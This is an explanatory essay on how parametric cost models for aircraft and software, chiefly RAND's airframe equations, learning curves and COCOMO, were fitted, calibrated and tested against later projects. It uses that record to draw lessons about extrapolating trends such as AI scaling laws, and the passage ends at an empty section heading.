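# What Software and Defense Cost Models Show About Extrapolating Trends

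## How parametric cost models turn past projects into forecasts

A parametric cost model is a formula that predicts a project's cost, or the labor it will take, from a few features that analysts can measure or guess before work starts. These are mainly weight and top speed for an aircraft, and mainly the number of lines of code for software. Analysts collect finished projects whose costs they know, fit a curve through them, and read the cost of the next project off the curve. Defense ministries and aerospace companies have worked this way since the 1950s, and software firms took up the method later. Besides budgeting, *Software development cost estimation approaches* (Boehm, Abts and Chulani, 2000) lists uses in trade-off analysis, project planning and deciding whether a new tool will pay for itself.

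A budget usually has to come long before a design. A government must estimate the cost of a new fighter years before anyone has drawn its parts, so estimators can't use the most direct method of pricing every component and task and adding them up. But somebody can usually say roughly how heavy and fast the aircraft must be. Raj (2024), in *Cost Considerations*, a course module for aircraft design students at Virginia Tech, gives this as the reason for using cost-estimating relationships early on. A cost-estimating relationship (CER) is the defense term for a fitted equation, such as one that predicts labor hours from weight and speed. Estimators could also ask experts or adjust the cost of a similar past project. Boehm and colleagues think the formulas work well for budgets and trade-offs, but see unprecedented situations as their main difficulty because analysts fit them to past experience.

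That difficulty makes the models interesting to people outside defense procurement. For some seventy years, estimators have fitted trends to past projects, projected them forward, and then learned the actual costs. Artificial intelligence forecasters now project curves from the same mathematical family, including scaling laws, which relate an AI model's training loss (a measure of its prediction error) to its size, data and compute.

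### Airframes: weight, speed and quantity

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force, was fitting equations to airframe costs in the 1950s. An airframe is roughly the aircraft without its engines and electronics. The idea itself may be much older: Large (1981), in *Development of Parametric Cost Models for Weapon Systems*, joked that Cheops could have priced the Great Pyramid with Y = aX, where X is the number of granite blocks. RAND's equations multiply powers of several features instead:

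hours = a × W^b × S^c × Q^d

Here "hours" means the hours of one kind of labor, such as manufacturing, for all the aircraft in the program. W is the empty weight in pounds, S the maximum speed in knots, and Q the number of aircraft. The constants a, b, c and d come from the data. The constant a sets the general level of the estimate, and the exponents b, c and d set how strongly hours respond to weight, speed and quantity. If b were 0.8, for example, doubling the weight would raise the hours by about 74%, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

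Hess and Romanoff (1987), in *Aircraft Airframe Cost Estimating Relationships*, fitted separate equations of this exponential type for engineering, tooling, manufacturing and quality-control hours, and others for materials, development support and flight testing. Their data came from 34 military aircraft that first flew between 1948 and 1978. Large, Campbell and Cates (1976), in *Parametric Equations for Estimating Aircraft Airframe Costs*, reported after extensive investigation that weight and speed explained differences in cost better than any other objective measure they could find.

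The labor equations give hours because hours are more stable than wages and prices, which change every year. The estimator then multiplies the hours by a current rate. Raj lists a 2012 rate of $98 per hour for manufacturing labor, including overheads.

### The learning curve

The quantity Q appears in the equation because the hundredth aircraft takes far less labor than the first. Workers repeat a task, get better at it, and the hours per unit fall. The usual formula for this is the learning curve:

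unit cost = C₁ × n^(−b)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, n is a unit's position in the production sequence, and b is a constant that sets how fast costs fall (unrelated to the weight exponent b above). Estimators rarely quote b itself. They speak of an "80% curve", which means that the cost of a unit falls to 80% of what it was each time n doubles. This requires 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.322.

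Suppose the first airframe takes 100,000 hours. On an 80% curve, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000, the eighth 51,200 and the hundredth about 22,700. Each doubling of output cuts the hours per airframe by 20%, which saves fewer hours each time. The second airframe takes 20,000 fewer hours than the first, but the hundredth takes under 6,000 fewer than the fiftieth.

Under an 80% learning curve, total hours over a production run grow roughly as Q^(1−0.322), or Q^0.678, where Q is the number of units. Doubling the run therefore raises total hours by about 60%. An airframe cost estimating relationship (CER) with a quantity exponent near 0.68 already includes an 80% learning curve, so an estimator who applied the curve again would count the learning twice.

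Small differences in the rate greatly change the labor hours per airframe by the end of a run. On an 85% curve the hundredth airframe takes about 34,000 hours, 50% more than on the 80% curve. Raj describes 80% as the industry standard for production labor. A standard figure is useful when no aircraft of the new type exists yet, but it is still a guess about how a factory that hasn't started work will perform.

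### Software and the failure of the linear formula

Software estimators began with rules of thumb. One was that a programmer on a large project produces about one checked-out instruction an hour, or 150 a month. Boehm's 1983 paper *Software Engineering Economics* compares this with a 1956 analysis of very large programs, which found a rate of about 64 instructions a month. Large programs evidently took more labor per instruction than the rule allowed, and a fixed rate can't account for that.

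In 1964 the Air Force hired the System Development Corporation (SDC) to find a better way to estimate software costs. SDC's researchers recorded 104 attributes of 169 software projects, and in 1965 they published the best linear formula they could find, a weighted sum of 13 of those attributes. The formula predicted poorly. According to Boehm, it gave a mean estimate of 40 person-months (a person-month is one person's work for a month) on SDC's own projects, with a standard deviation of 62. A project rated zero on every attribute came out at minus 33 person-months, and switching from a high-level language to assembly language added 7 person-months regardless of the program's size.

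The last oddity shows why the linear form failed. It adds a fixed amount of work for each feature, but a harder language makes every line harder to write. In *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation*, Boehm and Valerdi (2008) describe the rule that model builders drew from such failures. A feature that affects only one spot in the program, such as an extra instruction, should be added. A feature that affects the whole system, such as a security requirement, should be a multiplier. A feature that weighs more heavily on large projects than on small ones belongs in an exponent.

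Barry Boehm, then at the aerospace company TRW, built his Constructive Cost Model, COCOMO, on that pattern and published it in 1981 with constants from 63 projects. It struggled with software that teams developed in newer ways, so Boehm's group, by then at the University of Southern California (USC), refitted it to 161 projects and published the result in 2000 as COCOMO II. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives the equation:

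effort = A × Size^E × EM₁ × EM₂ × … × EM₁₇

Effort is in person-months of 152 hours each. Size is in KSLOC, thousands of source lines of code. A is a constant, 2.94 in the 2000 calibration, which reflects the average productivity of the projects in the database. Each EM is an effort multiplier for a cost driver, a rated feature of the project such as the skill of the programmers or the reliability the customer needs. A "nominal" rating has a multiplier of 1. For required reliability, a "high" rating has a multiplier of 1.10, which adds 10% to the effort, and a "very high" rating has a multiplier of 1.26.

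The exponent E comes from a second small formula:

E = 0.91 + 0.01 × (SF₁ + SF₂ + SF₃ + SF₄ + SF₅)

The five SFs, or scale factors, are ratings of how familiar the kind of product is, how flexible the requirements are, how early the team settles the architecture and its risks, how well the people involved cooperate, and how mature the organization's processes are.

For example, a project of 100 KSLOC with every rating nominal has scale factors of 3.72, 3.04, 4.24, 3.29 and 4.68. These add up to 18.97, so E is 0.91 + 0.1897, or about 1.10. Raising 100 to that power gives about 158, and multiplying by 2.94 gives an estimate of about 465 person-months, or some 70,000 hours of work. A companion equation converts this effort into a schedule of about 26 months, which implies an average team of 18 people.

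Because E is above 1, a program twice as large takes more than twice the effort. At 200 KSLOC, the same project takes about 997 person-months. The USC Center for Software Engineering attributes this to communication among more people and the work of fitting more pieces together. The scale factors also change the estimate for the 100 KSLOC project, from 194 person-months with the best possible ratings to 832 with the worst.

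### Straight lines in logarithms

All three formulas are power laws, and a power law becomes a straight line once you take logarithms. For the airframe equation:

ln(hours) = ln(a) + b × ln(W) + c × ln(S) + d × ln(Q)

The analyst takes the logarithm of every number in the database, which turns the curved relation between weight and hours into a linear equation whose slopes are the exponents. An ordinary regression then picks the constants that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Because the errors are measured in logarithms, a forecast of half the true cost counts as equally bad as a forecast of double, whether the project took ten person-months or ten thousand.

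A line fitted to logged data passes near the median project, but the average project costs more than the median one because overruns tend to be larger than underruns. If the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms, the average is about 13% above the line, and an agency that budgets every project at the line's estimate will run short overall. Estimators are still working on this problem. Part of the March issue of the journal of their professional association (ICEAA, 2026) covers learning curves that don't use the logarithmic transformation, and ways to combine them with cost-estimating relationships (CERs).

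Calibration means setting a model's constants to fit a given set of past projects, and it can be limited to some of the constants. The COCOMO II manual shows how an organization can adjust only A to fit its own record. For each past project, the organization subtracts the logarithm of the effort the formula gives without A from the logarithm of the actual effort. It then averages these differences and takes the exponential of the average to get A. In the manual's example of eight invented projects, the average is 0.96, which makes A about 2.62 instead of 2.94. This lowers every estimate by 11% without changing the slope of the line, so the estimate for the 100 KSLOC project is now about 415 person-months. The USC Center for Software Engineering recommends using at least five projects to calibrate A.

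The researchers also used expert judgment to set the published constants of COCOMO II. They combined it with the data using a Bayesian method that gives more weight to whichever source is more precise for a given constant. According to Boehm and Valerdi, this version predicted the 161 projects considerably better than pure regression did, because it fit less of the noise.

### What a good fit leaves open

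Papers on cost models usually report R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the formula accounts for. An R² of 1 means that the formula fits every project exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than predicting the average. Values near 0.9 are common, but they are less reassuring than they seem because R² depends heavily on how widely the sample is spread.

In an invented example, a database holds projects so varied that the natural logarithm of their effort has a standard deviation of 1.5, so the largest took several hundred times as much work as the smallest. If the scatter around the fitted line is 0.5, R² is 1 − 0.25/2.25, or 0.89, but about a third of the projects still miss the line by more than a factor of 1.65 in either direction. If the same relation is fitted to projects of similar size, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 and the same scatter, R² falls to 0.49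 because the projects vary less, although the forecasts would be just as useful to a manager.

R² never falls when the analyst adds another variable, even a useless one, and a formula with as many constants as projects fits every project perfectly. Neural networks have a great many constants, so they can fit past projects closely and still forecast poorly. Boehm and Valerdi cite networks that came within 10% on the projects used to train them but that were in many cases much less accurate on others.

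The other common measure is the mean magnitude of relative error, or MMRE. It is the absolute error divided by the actual value, averaged over all projects. MMRE is easier to interpret than R², but it favors models that tend to guess low, because an underestimate can't be off by more than 100% and an overestimate can be off by any amount. For example, an estimate of 200 for a project that took 400 is off by 50%, while an estimate of 400 for one that took 200 is off by 100%.

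Some researchers instead count how many estimates fall within a set margin of the actual result. Boehm and Valerdi report that COCOMO II came within 30% of the actual effort for 75% of its projects, and for 80% after local calibration. For schedules, the figure was 64%. The model's constants were fitted to these same projects, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it would predict others. A fair check needs an out-of-sample test, on projects not used in the fit. Even that test can be too easy if the new projects come from the same years and the same kind of work as the old ones.

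### Beyond the data in size, time and technology

Estimators can go beyond their data in several ways, one of which is project size. If the largest program in the database has 500 KSLOC and the next will have 5,000, the estimator is extrapolating, and any error in the fitted exponent matters more the further the forecast is from the data. If the fitted exponent is 1.10 and the true one is 1.20, the forecast will be about 21% too low for a project ten times as large as the typical one in the data, and about 37% too low for one a hundred times as large. The error would go unnoticed within the range of the data. In *A Critique of Aircraft Airframe Cost Models*, Large and Gillespie (1977) ran a similar test on seven airframe models, checking whether their results stayed reasonable over a broad range of inputs. They found deficiencies in every model and advised caution with all of them, though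 the newer models looked better than the older ones.

A project can be ordinary in size and still require extrapolation because it comes later than the projects used to fit the model. COCOMO's equation has no term for the date, so using it for next year's project assumes that the relation between lines of code and effort will stay the same. Boehm and Valerdi recall that in the 1980s people in the field compared themselves to Tycho Brahe, the astronomer whose observations later let Kepler work out the laws of planetary motion. They concede that software projects, unlike planets, did not keep behaving the same way. The 1981 model had a cost driver for turnaround time, the wait before the computer returned a programmer's results, which Boehm's group dropped from COCOMO II because it had become obsolete.

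Some trends use the date as the horizontal axis, as when an analyst plots the price of a fighter against its year of introduction. Any forecast from such a trend, such as one for 2035 from a line that ends in 2026, is an extrapolation because future years are always outside the data. A COCOMO user, by contrast, can hope that the next project resembles an earlier one.

RAND's airframe equations are based on aluminum aircraft, but designers have since moved on to other materials. Raj relays a table of what engineers call fudge factors, which multiply the hours by 1.1 to 1.8 for graphite-epoxy composites or titanium and by 1.5 to 2 for steel. These ranges are wide enough to outweigh most of what the fitted equation contributes. If aluminum would take 100,000 hours, composites might take 110,000 or 180,000. A multiplier also leaves the equation's exponents unchanged, so using one assumes that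 the new material raises the cost of light and heavy aircraft by the same percentage.

Even when the technology is familiar, data on one type of aircraft can be too sparse or too uneven for fitting a curve. In a companion study, Hess and Romanoff found no single acceptable equation for bombers and transports, and advised estimators to work by analogy or use the equations for all aircraft types instead.

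### Four ways a fitted formula fails

When a fitted formula's forecast misses by more than ordinary scatter, it is usually for one or more of four reasons. The examples in this table are invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift | The constant changes and the slope does not | A new riveting machine takes a fifth off the hours for every airframe, light or heavy |
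| Slope change | The rate of growth or decline itself changes | Unit costs fell 20% with each doubling of output for ten years, and now fall 5% |
| Change of measure | The input no longer stands for what it stood for when analysts fitted the model | Programmers adopt a generator that writes fifty lines for every line they type |
| Input error | The formula is sound, but someone gave it a wrong forecast of size, quantity or design | The estimator enters 100 KSLOC and the team delivers 200 |

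A level shift is the easiest of these to repair, because recalibrating the constant A, as in the eight-project example, corrects it. Recalibration requires a few finished projects from after the shift, which the first people to use a new technology don't have.

A change in what a measure represents is easy to overlook because the numbers entered into the formula look the same. Lines of code are especially prone to this. The COCOMO II manual converts function points, a count of what a program does for its users, into lines of code. One function point takes on average 320 lines in basic assembly language, 128 in C and 53 in Java, so a team that moves from assembly to Java delivers the same functions in a sixth of the lines. The manual also describes a case, from a study published in 1991, in which software tools automatically translated 80% of an old COBOL program. COCOMO estimated 152 person-months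 for the job, but it took 35 because tools had written most of the code. The USC Center for Software Engineering responded by taking such code out of the main equation and giving it a separate rate of 2,400 statements per person-month.

Parametric models are attractive when a project has no design yet, but the missing design is also the source of input error. Boehm judged that a software cost estimate can be off by a factor of four either way when people first discuss the project. The factor falls to two once they settle on a concept, 1.5 with a written requirements specification, and 1.25 after the main design work. These ranges are subjective and meant to hold 80% of the time. For the project at 465 person-months, a factor of four covers about 116 to 1,860 person-months. Most of that range reflects doubt about what the team will build. An early edition of the University of Southern California's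 *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* illustrates this with the actual sizes and efforts of seven programs. All seven implemented the same cost model, but their makers had different ideas of what a "friendly user interface" required.

Telling these failures apart after the fact takes some work. Suppose the project planned at 100 KSLOC takes 997 person-months. If the team delivered 200 KSLOC, the formula was right and the size forecast was wrong, which rerunning the formula with the actual size would confirm. If the team delivered the planned 100 KSLOC, one project isn't enough to tell whether the cause was bad luck, a level shift, a slope change or a change of measure. Later projects of various sizes can help narrow down the cause. A level shift changes the effort on all of them by about the same percentage, while a slope change produces a percentage error that grows with project size. A change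 of measure can look like either one, so an estimator who suspects it has to check how people now produce the lines of code.

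## Software cost models tested on projects they were not fitted to

People in software estimation still cite the test by Chris Kemerer of Carnegie Mellon University. He summarized it in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models* (1986) and published a journal article of the same title in 1987. Kemerer obtained the records of 15 finished projects from a national consulting firm that built data-processing systems for businesses and nonprofit organizations. Most of the programs were in COBOL, and they averaged about 200,000 lines.

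Kemerer ran four models on these projects. COCOMO and SLIM, a commercial model by Lawrence Putnam, both start from lines of code, while the other two don't use line counts. Function Points, which Allan Albrecht developed at IBM, counts the inputs, outputs, inquiries and files that a system handles. ESTIMACS, also commercial, uses answers to 25 questions about the client's organization and the planned system. Kemerer entered the sizes of the finished programs, which managers don't know at the start of a project, so a wrong size forecast can't explain the results.

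When four cost models were tested on projects they were not fitted to, the mean relative error was 85% for ESTIMACS, about 100% for Function Points, about 600% for COCOMO and 772% for SLIM. COCOMO and SLIM, which are based on lines of code, greatly overestimated the effort. The projects took 219 person-months on average, while the average estimate was 1,292 from COCOMO and 2,060 from SLIM (Heemstra, *Software Cost Estimation*, 1992).

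### Mostly a level shift

*A Literature Survey on the Accuracy of Software Effort Estimation Models* (Arnuphaptrairong, 2016) reprints Kemerer's project-by-project figures for the version of COCOMO that did best, which had a mean error of 584%. COCOMO overestimated all 15 projects, by factors from 1.8 to 37, with a median of 4.0. The median was 3.7 among the seven projects that took the least work and 4.0 among the seven that took the most. Because the median barely changes with the size of the job, the error looks mainly like a level shift.

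The evidence for that is good but not conclusive. When the projects are sorted by COCOMO's estimate instead of by actual effort, the median factor by which the model overestimates is 2.5 for the seven lowest estimates and 5.9 for the seven highest. Some of that gap comes from the sorting itself, because a project that the model badly overestimates lands among the high estimates. Fifteen projects are too few to rule out a modest slope error as well.

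COCOMO's estimates preserved much of the order of the projects by actual effort. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effort is 0.79, where 1 would mean that all 15 projects were in the right order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. Kemerer measured fit by R², after a regression that allowed for calibration, and the best model, SLIM, reached 88%. In a sample like this one, R² can depend heavily on one or two projects. COCOMO's R² is 0.63 on the 15 reprinted projects but falls to 0.05 without the largest, which took 1,107 person-months. The low figure is mostly due to one project, for which COCOMO predicted 4,249 person-months and the firm needed 116. Removing that project as well raises R² to 0.55.

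Recalibrating as the COCOMO II manual describes would mean dividing every estimate by the same number, here about 4.7. This cuts the mean relative error from 584% to 89% and the median from 300% to 46%. These figures understate the error to expect on new projects, because the 4.7 comes from the same 15 projects. The scatter between projects also remains. The 116 person-month job still gets an estimate of about 900, and a job that took 83 person-months gets one of 32. The cost drivers are meant to account for such differences, but Kemerer concluded that none of the four models captured productivity very well.

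Function Points had a smaller error in the level of its estimates, but its printed errors imply that it predicted about −53 person-months for one project and −3 for another. SDC's linear formula had also produced negative estimates in 1965.

Kemerer thought that ESTIMACS and Function Points had lower average errors because their developers had built them from business data-processing projects. COCOMO's data came largely from other kinds of software. Boehm's group accepted the point in *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes* (1995), citing Kemerer on COCOMO's increasing difficulty with business software.

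In a more extreme case, Arnuphaptrairong applied function points to 13 programs by master's students and overestimated the effort for every one, with a mean error of 1,624%. The error depended heavily on the assumed number of hours per function point, and the better rate was easy to identify only in hindsight, when the students' actual hours were known. A published rate of about 17 hours gave an error of 1,747%, while another published rate of 2.2 hours gave 189%.

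### Does a company need its own data?

Kemerer advised organizations to collect their own project records and calibrate on them. That is slow and expensive, so it matters whether other companies' records are good enough. Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested this in *An Assessment and Comparison of Common Software Cost Estimation Modeling Techniques* (1999), using 206 business software projects from 26 companies in Finland. The companies recorded their projects with the same tool and definitions, and the organizers of the database contacted them to check the data.

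Six of the companies had contributed more than ten projects each. Briand and colleagues set aside one of these companies at a time, fitted models to all the other companies' projects, and tested them on that company's projects. The median error was 44% for an ordinary regression on logged data and 39% for a regression tree, which sorts projects into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and uses each group's typical productivity.

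One bank had supplied 63 projects, which allowed a direct comparison. Regressions fitted to the bank's own projects had a median error of 41% on other projects from the same bank. Regressions fitted only to the other companies had a median error of 47% on the bank's projects. For regression trees the figure was 46% either way. None of these differences was statistically significant. (The researchers split the bank's projects at random, so some predictions used later projects to predict earlier ones, which tests in date order do not allow.)

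This is compatible with Kemerer's result. His firm's projects differed from those behind COCOMO and SLIM in the kind of software, while the Finnish companies were all building similar business systems on similar machines and measured them the same way. The type of work seems to affect the level of effort much more than the employer does. Even with local data, the estimates still scattered widely. Briand and colleagues had 15 rated productivity factors and unusually careful records, but still called their errors far from satisfactory for practical use.

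### The search for a better method

Researchers have spent much of their effort trying to replace regression. Jørgensen and Shepperd (2007) searched more than 100 journals issue by issue for *A Systematic Review of Software Development Cost Estimation Studies* and found 304 papers on software cost estimation. A popular alternative to regression was estimation by analogy, in which a program finds the most similar finished projects and uses their effort, sometimes adjusted, as the forecast. Of 20 studies that compared the two methods, nine favored analogy, seven favored regression and four were inconclusive. In Briand and colleagues' data, analogy did worse, with median errors of around 60% across companies.

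Jørgensen and Shepperd also checked how fairly researchers cited each other, and used one of Shepperd's own papers as an example of unfair citation. It had called the results for estimation by analogy encouraging based on six studies, three of which he had co-written. Almost two decades later, in *Estimating software project effort using analogies*, Shepperd (2025) wrote that he and his co-author undeniably had a preferred outcome in their 1997 study, and that it may have influenced their analysis without their noticing. He also regretted following everyone else in using mean relative error.

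That measure is part of the reason the studies disagree. Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd (2005), in *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, simulated the usual comparison between a regression and a machine-learning model, which uses one dataset, predicts each project from all the others, and chooses the better model by average error. They found the procedure unreliable. If so, a single published result favoring a new method is weak evidence about which one a manager should use.

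*Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (Menzies, Yang and colleagues, 2016) compared COCOMO II, with its constants from 2000 unchanged, against newer methods on four datasets of finished projects that included COCOMO's ratings. The newer methods predicted each project's effort after training on the other projects in its dataset. The score is a method's error as a percentage of the error from guessing, where each guess is the actual effort of another project drawn at random. A score of 100 means the method did no better than guessing. The table gives median scores.

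| Method | 63 projects, 1970s | 92 NASA projects, to 1993 | 93 projects, to 2005 | 17 NASA projects, to 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO II, constants of 2000 | 3 | 15 | 13 | 34 |
| Regression tree | 13 | 34 | 14 | 46 |
| Most similar project, all ratings | 30 | 33 | 22 | 49 |
| Most similar project, lines of code only | 19 | 23 | 21 | 75 |
| Regression baseline proposed in 2015 | 75 | 53 | 94 | 90 |

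No newer method ranked above COCOMO II on any of the four. Two elaborate analogy methods scored especially badly on the latest NASA projects, at 87 and 100.

The columns are not equally reliable. Boehm's group used the 1970s projects in building COCOMO II, so the score of 3 partly measures how well the model fits data it was built on. The scores of 13 and 34 come from the projects to 2005 and to 2010, none of which were in that data. On the 17 latest projects, the researchers' statistical test found no significant difference between COCOMO II and the regression tree, or even between COCOMO II and the methods that used lines of code alone. Boehm was also one of the five people who ran the comparison. Anyone who rates a team's skill after the project has ended may know how it went, so the ratings could reflect the outcome the model is meant to predict.

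Still, effort plainly depends on a lot besides lines of code. Among the NASA projects that Menzies and colleagues list, a program of 24,000 lines took 648 person-months, while one of 173,000 lines took 329.

### Too many constants for 63 projects?

Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, thinks COCOMO deserves no serious attention. In his post *COCOMO* (2016), he objects that Boehm used 63 projects to support a model with 17 inputs, and later 161 projects to support one with 23. With so few projects per constant, the fitted values can reflect quirks of particular projects rather than general effects.

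Jones also refitted the simplest form of the 1981 model, which predicts effort from size alone, to Boehm's published data. He got roughly the same equations as Boehm for two of the three classes of project. For the third, small teams doing familiar work, Boehm had effort = 2.4 × KSLOC^1.05 and Jones got 8.2 × KSLOC^0.6. The two equations give similar estimates at 10 KSLOC, 27 and 33 person-months, but at 100 KSLOC they give 302 and 130. Effort per line rises with program size in Boehm's equation but falls sharply in Jones's.

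Many of the estimates in Boehm's printed table don't match his own equations, so Jones suspects the table contains errors. Part of the gap may therefore come from bad data. Either way, the refit shows that the original data did not precisely determine the slope for this class.

The model can still predict well despite Jones's argument. Boehm used expert judgment as well as regression to set his cost drivers, and Menzies and colleagues describe meetings at TRW where experts worked out each driver's relative weight, before and alongside the data. Many different sets of constants can also give similar forecasts, so a model can have several wrong constants and still do well on new projects of the same general kind. The scores on the projects to 2005 and 2010 test this, and a badly overfitted model should not have come first on them, but they can't show that any single constant is right. Jones's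 argument implies that a user who relies on one driver's multiplier, for instance to decide whether better tools will pay for themselves, has much less support from the model than one who only wants the total.

Beating other methods means little if those methods are poor. In 2012, Martin Shepperd and Stephen MacDonell proposed comparing models with random guessing, and concluded that many published models barely beat it. The table has examples, such as the regression baseline's scores of 90 and 94. COCOMO II easily beats random guessing on all four datasets. The 63 projects from the 1970s include some business software, but those projects were used to build the model, so they are a weak test of how it would do on projects like Kemerer's.

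### Formulas against experienced managers

Most software firms estimate effort by asking somebody who has run similar projects, not by using a formula. *Software-Effort Estimation* (1991) gave five experienced project managers the data on ten real projects from Kemerer's set and asked how much effort each would take. *Case-Based Reasoning in Software Effort Estimation* (Vicinanza, Prietula and Mukhopadhyay, 1990) reports that the most accurate manager had a mean error of 32%, against 106% for Function Points and 758% for COCOMO, from the same inputs.

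COCOMO was uncalibrated, which accounts for most of its 758% error. But the manager also had a higher R² (0.95) than COCOMO (0.70) or Function Points (0.60), and R² does not penalize estimates that are consistently too high or too low. The manager was the best of five, and the best result of five on only ten projects is partly luck. Vicinanza and colleagues therefore gave the same manager five more projects, and the manager beat the formulas again. The manager estimated effort by recalling a similar past project and adjusting its effort for the differences.

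Other experts have done much worse. Heemstra describes an experiment in which 14 experienced project leaders estimated a small project from a description written as if it had not yet begun. The project had taken eight person-months, but their estimates averaged 28. They then used two software packages, which gave averages of 28 and 49, and their final estimates again averaged 28. Heemstra also reports a survey of 364 organizations, in which the 51 that used cost models estimated no better than the others. He blames the way they used the models, mostly without calibration.

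Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, collected 16 studies that compared expert judgment with formal models. The experts had the lower average error in ten of them. They tended to be more accurate when nobody had calibrated the model to the organization, and when they knew things the model had no input for, such as which programmers would do the work, or that one of those programmers had already solved a very similar problem.

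This result is unusual, because simple statistical formulas have matched or beaten experts for decades in medicine, psychology and many other fields. Formulas do well there because they give the same answer to the same facts and weight each fact by how well it predicts. Jørgensen offers two reasons why software might differ. First, the relation between size and effort is less stable than a biological one, since tools and methods keep changing. Second, a fair comparison, with identical information for experts and models, would take away much of what an expert normally knows. He cites forecasting research in other fields in which judgment did better in unstable conditions and models did better in stable ones.

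One reason Boehm distrusted expert consensus was an experience at TRW in 1976. A division manager told him about having just signed proposals that committed the company to software budgets of over $50 million. The company's best experts agreed on the figures, but none could explain why the cost was $50 million and not $30 million or $100 million. A formula at least shows which input made the estimate high, and lets a manager change that input and see how the estimate changes. Boehm and Jørgensen took opposite sides on formulas versus expert judgment in *IEEE Software* in 2009.

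Expert estimates are also biased, and are usually too low. Jørgensen cites a review that found software projects take on average 30% to 40% more effort than estimated, and he blames part of this on bidding, which favors the company with the most optimistic figure. When professionals give a range they are 90% sure of, the actual effort falls inside it only 60% to 70% of the time. The uncalibrated formulas Kemerer tested gave estimates that were too high, which is an argument for combining them with expert estimates. Four of Jørgensen's 16 studies tried a combination, and it was about as accurate as the best single method, which a manager can't identify beforehand.

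## Software models tested in date order

A manager can learn only from projects that have already ended, but many tests of cost models predict each past project from all the others, including later ones. In 2008 and 2009, software estimation researchers Chris Lokan and Emilia Mendes compared this procedure with one that uses only earlier projects, using data from a single organization. The models looked significantly more accurate when they could also use later projects. Part of that gap may arise because models restricted to earlier projects have little data for predicting the first few. Even so, accuracy on a random sample of past projects is an optimistic guide to accuracy on next year's project.

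### What defeated the 1981 model

COCOMO has an unusually long record in date order, because Boehm fitted it to projects of the 1970s and his group later published an explanation of why it had stopped working for some kinds of software. *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes* reports that the 1981 model and its 1987 update, Ada COCOMO, still suited custom software that a contractor built to a specification. Besides the business software that Kemerer tested, the models were increasingly unsuited to object-oriented programs, projects that build and revise a product in rounds, and systems assembled from off-the-shelf components.

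Some of these practices changed what the formula's numbers meant. A team that buys components writes fewer lines of code but spends time choosing and connecting the components. When a team works in rounds, there is no obvious point to stop counting effort.

The 1981 model gave each project one of three fixed exponents, 1.05, 1.12 or 1.20, according to its class. Ada COCOMO replaced the 1.20 with a range from 1.04 to 1.24, which depended on how early the team dealt with risks, how solid the architecture was, how stable the requirements were and how mature the process was. For a program of 100 KSLOC, the estimated effort at the top of that range is 2.5 times the estimate at the bottom. The 1995 draft of COCOMO II extended this variable exponent to all classes of project.

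Boehm's group also changed how the model counts reused code. The 1981 version converted it into an equivalent number of new lines:

equivalent lines = adapted lines × (0.4 × DM + 0.3 × CM + 0.3 × IM) / 100

DM and CM are the percentages of the design and code that the team modifies, and IM is the percentage of the original integration work that it has to repeat. The old formula therefore assigned no cost to code reused without changes. Records of nearly 3,000 reused modules at NASA showed that even an unmodified module cost about 5% as much as a new one, because somebody had to find and assess it. Small modifications cost far more than was proportional to their size, because programmers had to understand the code before changing it. The 1995 formula added terms for both costs. If a team adapts 10,000 lines with all three percentages at 10, the old formula counts them as 1,000 new lines. The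 1995 formula counts them as 4,400, assuming code of average clarity and some testing of the module. The flaw was in the model from the start, but it presumably did little harm until reuse became common.

The list of cost drivers changed too. In *COCOMO II*, Clark (1998) counts five drivers removed and seven added, though some of these were replacements under new names. The "modern programming practices" driver became part of a broader rating of process maturity. Clark (2016) presented a draft of COCOMO III that dropped two more drivers, including the documentation driver that COCOMO II had introduced, and listed a security driver.

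The version of COCOMO that TRW used in 1978 had no driver for software tools, since the company's past projects had all used much the same mainframe tools. Then some microprocessor projects cost far more than expected, and an investigation found that poor tools were the main reason. Boehm and nine colleagues describe this case in *Cost Estimation* (2000), an issue of the US defense software journal CrossTalk. No regression on TRW's earlier records could have revealed the effect, because the tools hardly varied between projects.

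They also argue that estimates will never improve steadily. A new method, such as assembling a system from bought components, raises both productivity and estimation error, because the old ratings no longer fit. They illustrate this with a sketched curve, not data, but the 1995 paper reports a consistent case from an investment bank, where developers used a new tool for composing applications. Their output was measured in object points, a weighted count of screens, reports and code modules. In the first year, with the tool unfinished and the developers new to it, 12 projects averaged 7 object points per person-month. In the second year, 7 projects averaged 25. A model calibrated on the first year would have overestimated the effort needed in the second by a factor of about 3.6.

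### A driver with the wrong sign

Refitting also caused problems. *Calibrating the COCOMO II Post-Architecture model* (Clark, Devnani-Chulani and Boehm, 1998) describes the first calibration of the new model, on 83 projects. Derek Jones's blog, Shape of Code, counts 22 constants in the model, which leaves fewer than four projects for each. The regression implied, implausibly, that software meant for reuse in many systems costs less to develop than software meant for one. Such results are common when the sample is small and the ratings are correlated, because the regression can't separate their effects. In *Measuring the Heterogeneity of Cross-company Dataset*, Chen, Yang and colleagues call coefficients with the wrong sign the most serious of the recurring problems in calibrating COCOMO.

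For the 1997 release, Boehm's group set each constant by giving 90% of the weight to the experts' value and 10% to the regression's. The 2000 release instead used Bayesian weights, which are inversely proportional to the square of each estimate's margin of error. Suppose experts think that one step up the reuse scale adds 10% to effort, give or take 5 points, while the regression finds a 10% saving, give or take 10. The experts' margin is half as wide, so their estimate gets four times the weight. The result is 0.8 × 10% − 0.2 × 10%, an increase of 6%. The fixed 1997 weights would have given 8%.

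The 1997 version of COCOMO II came within 30% of actual effort on only 52% of its projects, compared with 75% for the 2000 version. The database had also grown from 83 to 161 projects, so the new weights can't account for all of the improvement. Chulani, Boehm and Steece (1999), in *Bayesian Analysis of Empirical Software Engineering Cost Models*, attribute the difficulty of keeping such models accurate to rapid changes in software development. Expert judgment keeps a small or muddled sample from producing absurd constants, but it does not remove that difficulty, because experts also learned from past projects.

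### Did the formula age, or did the projects change?

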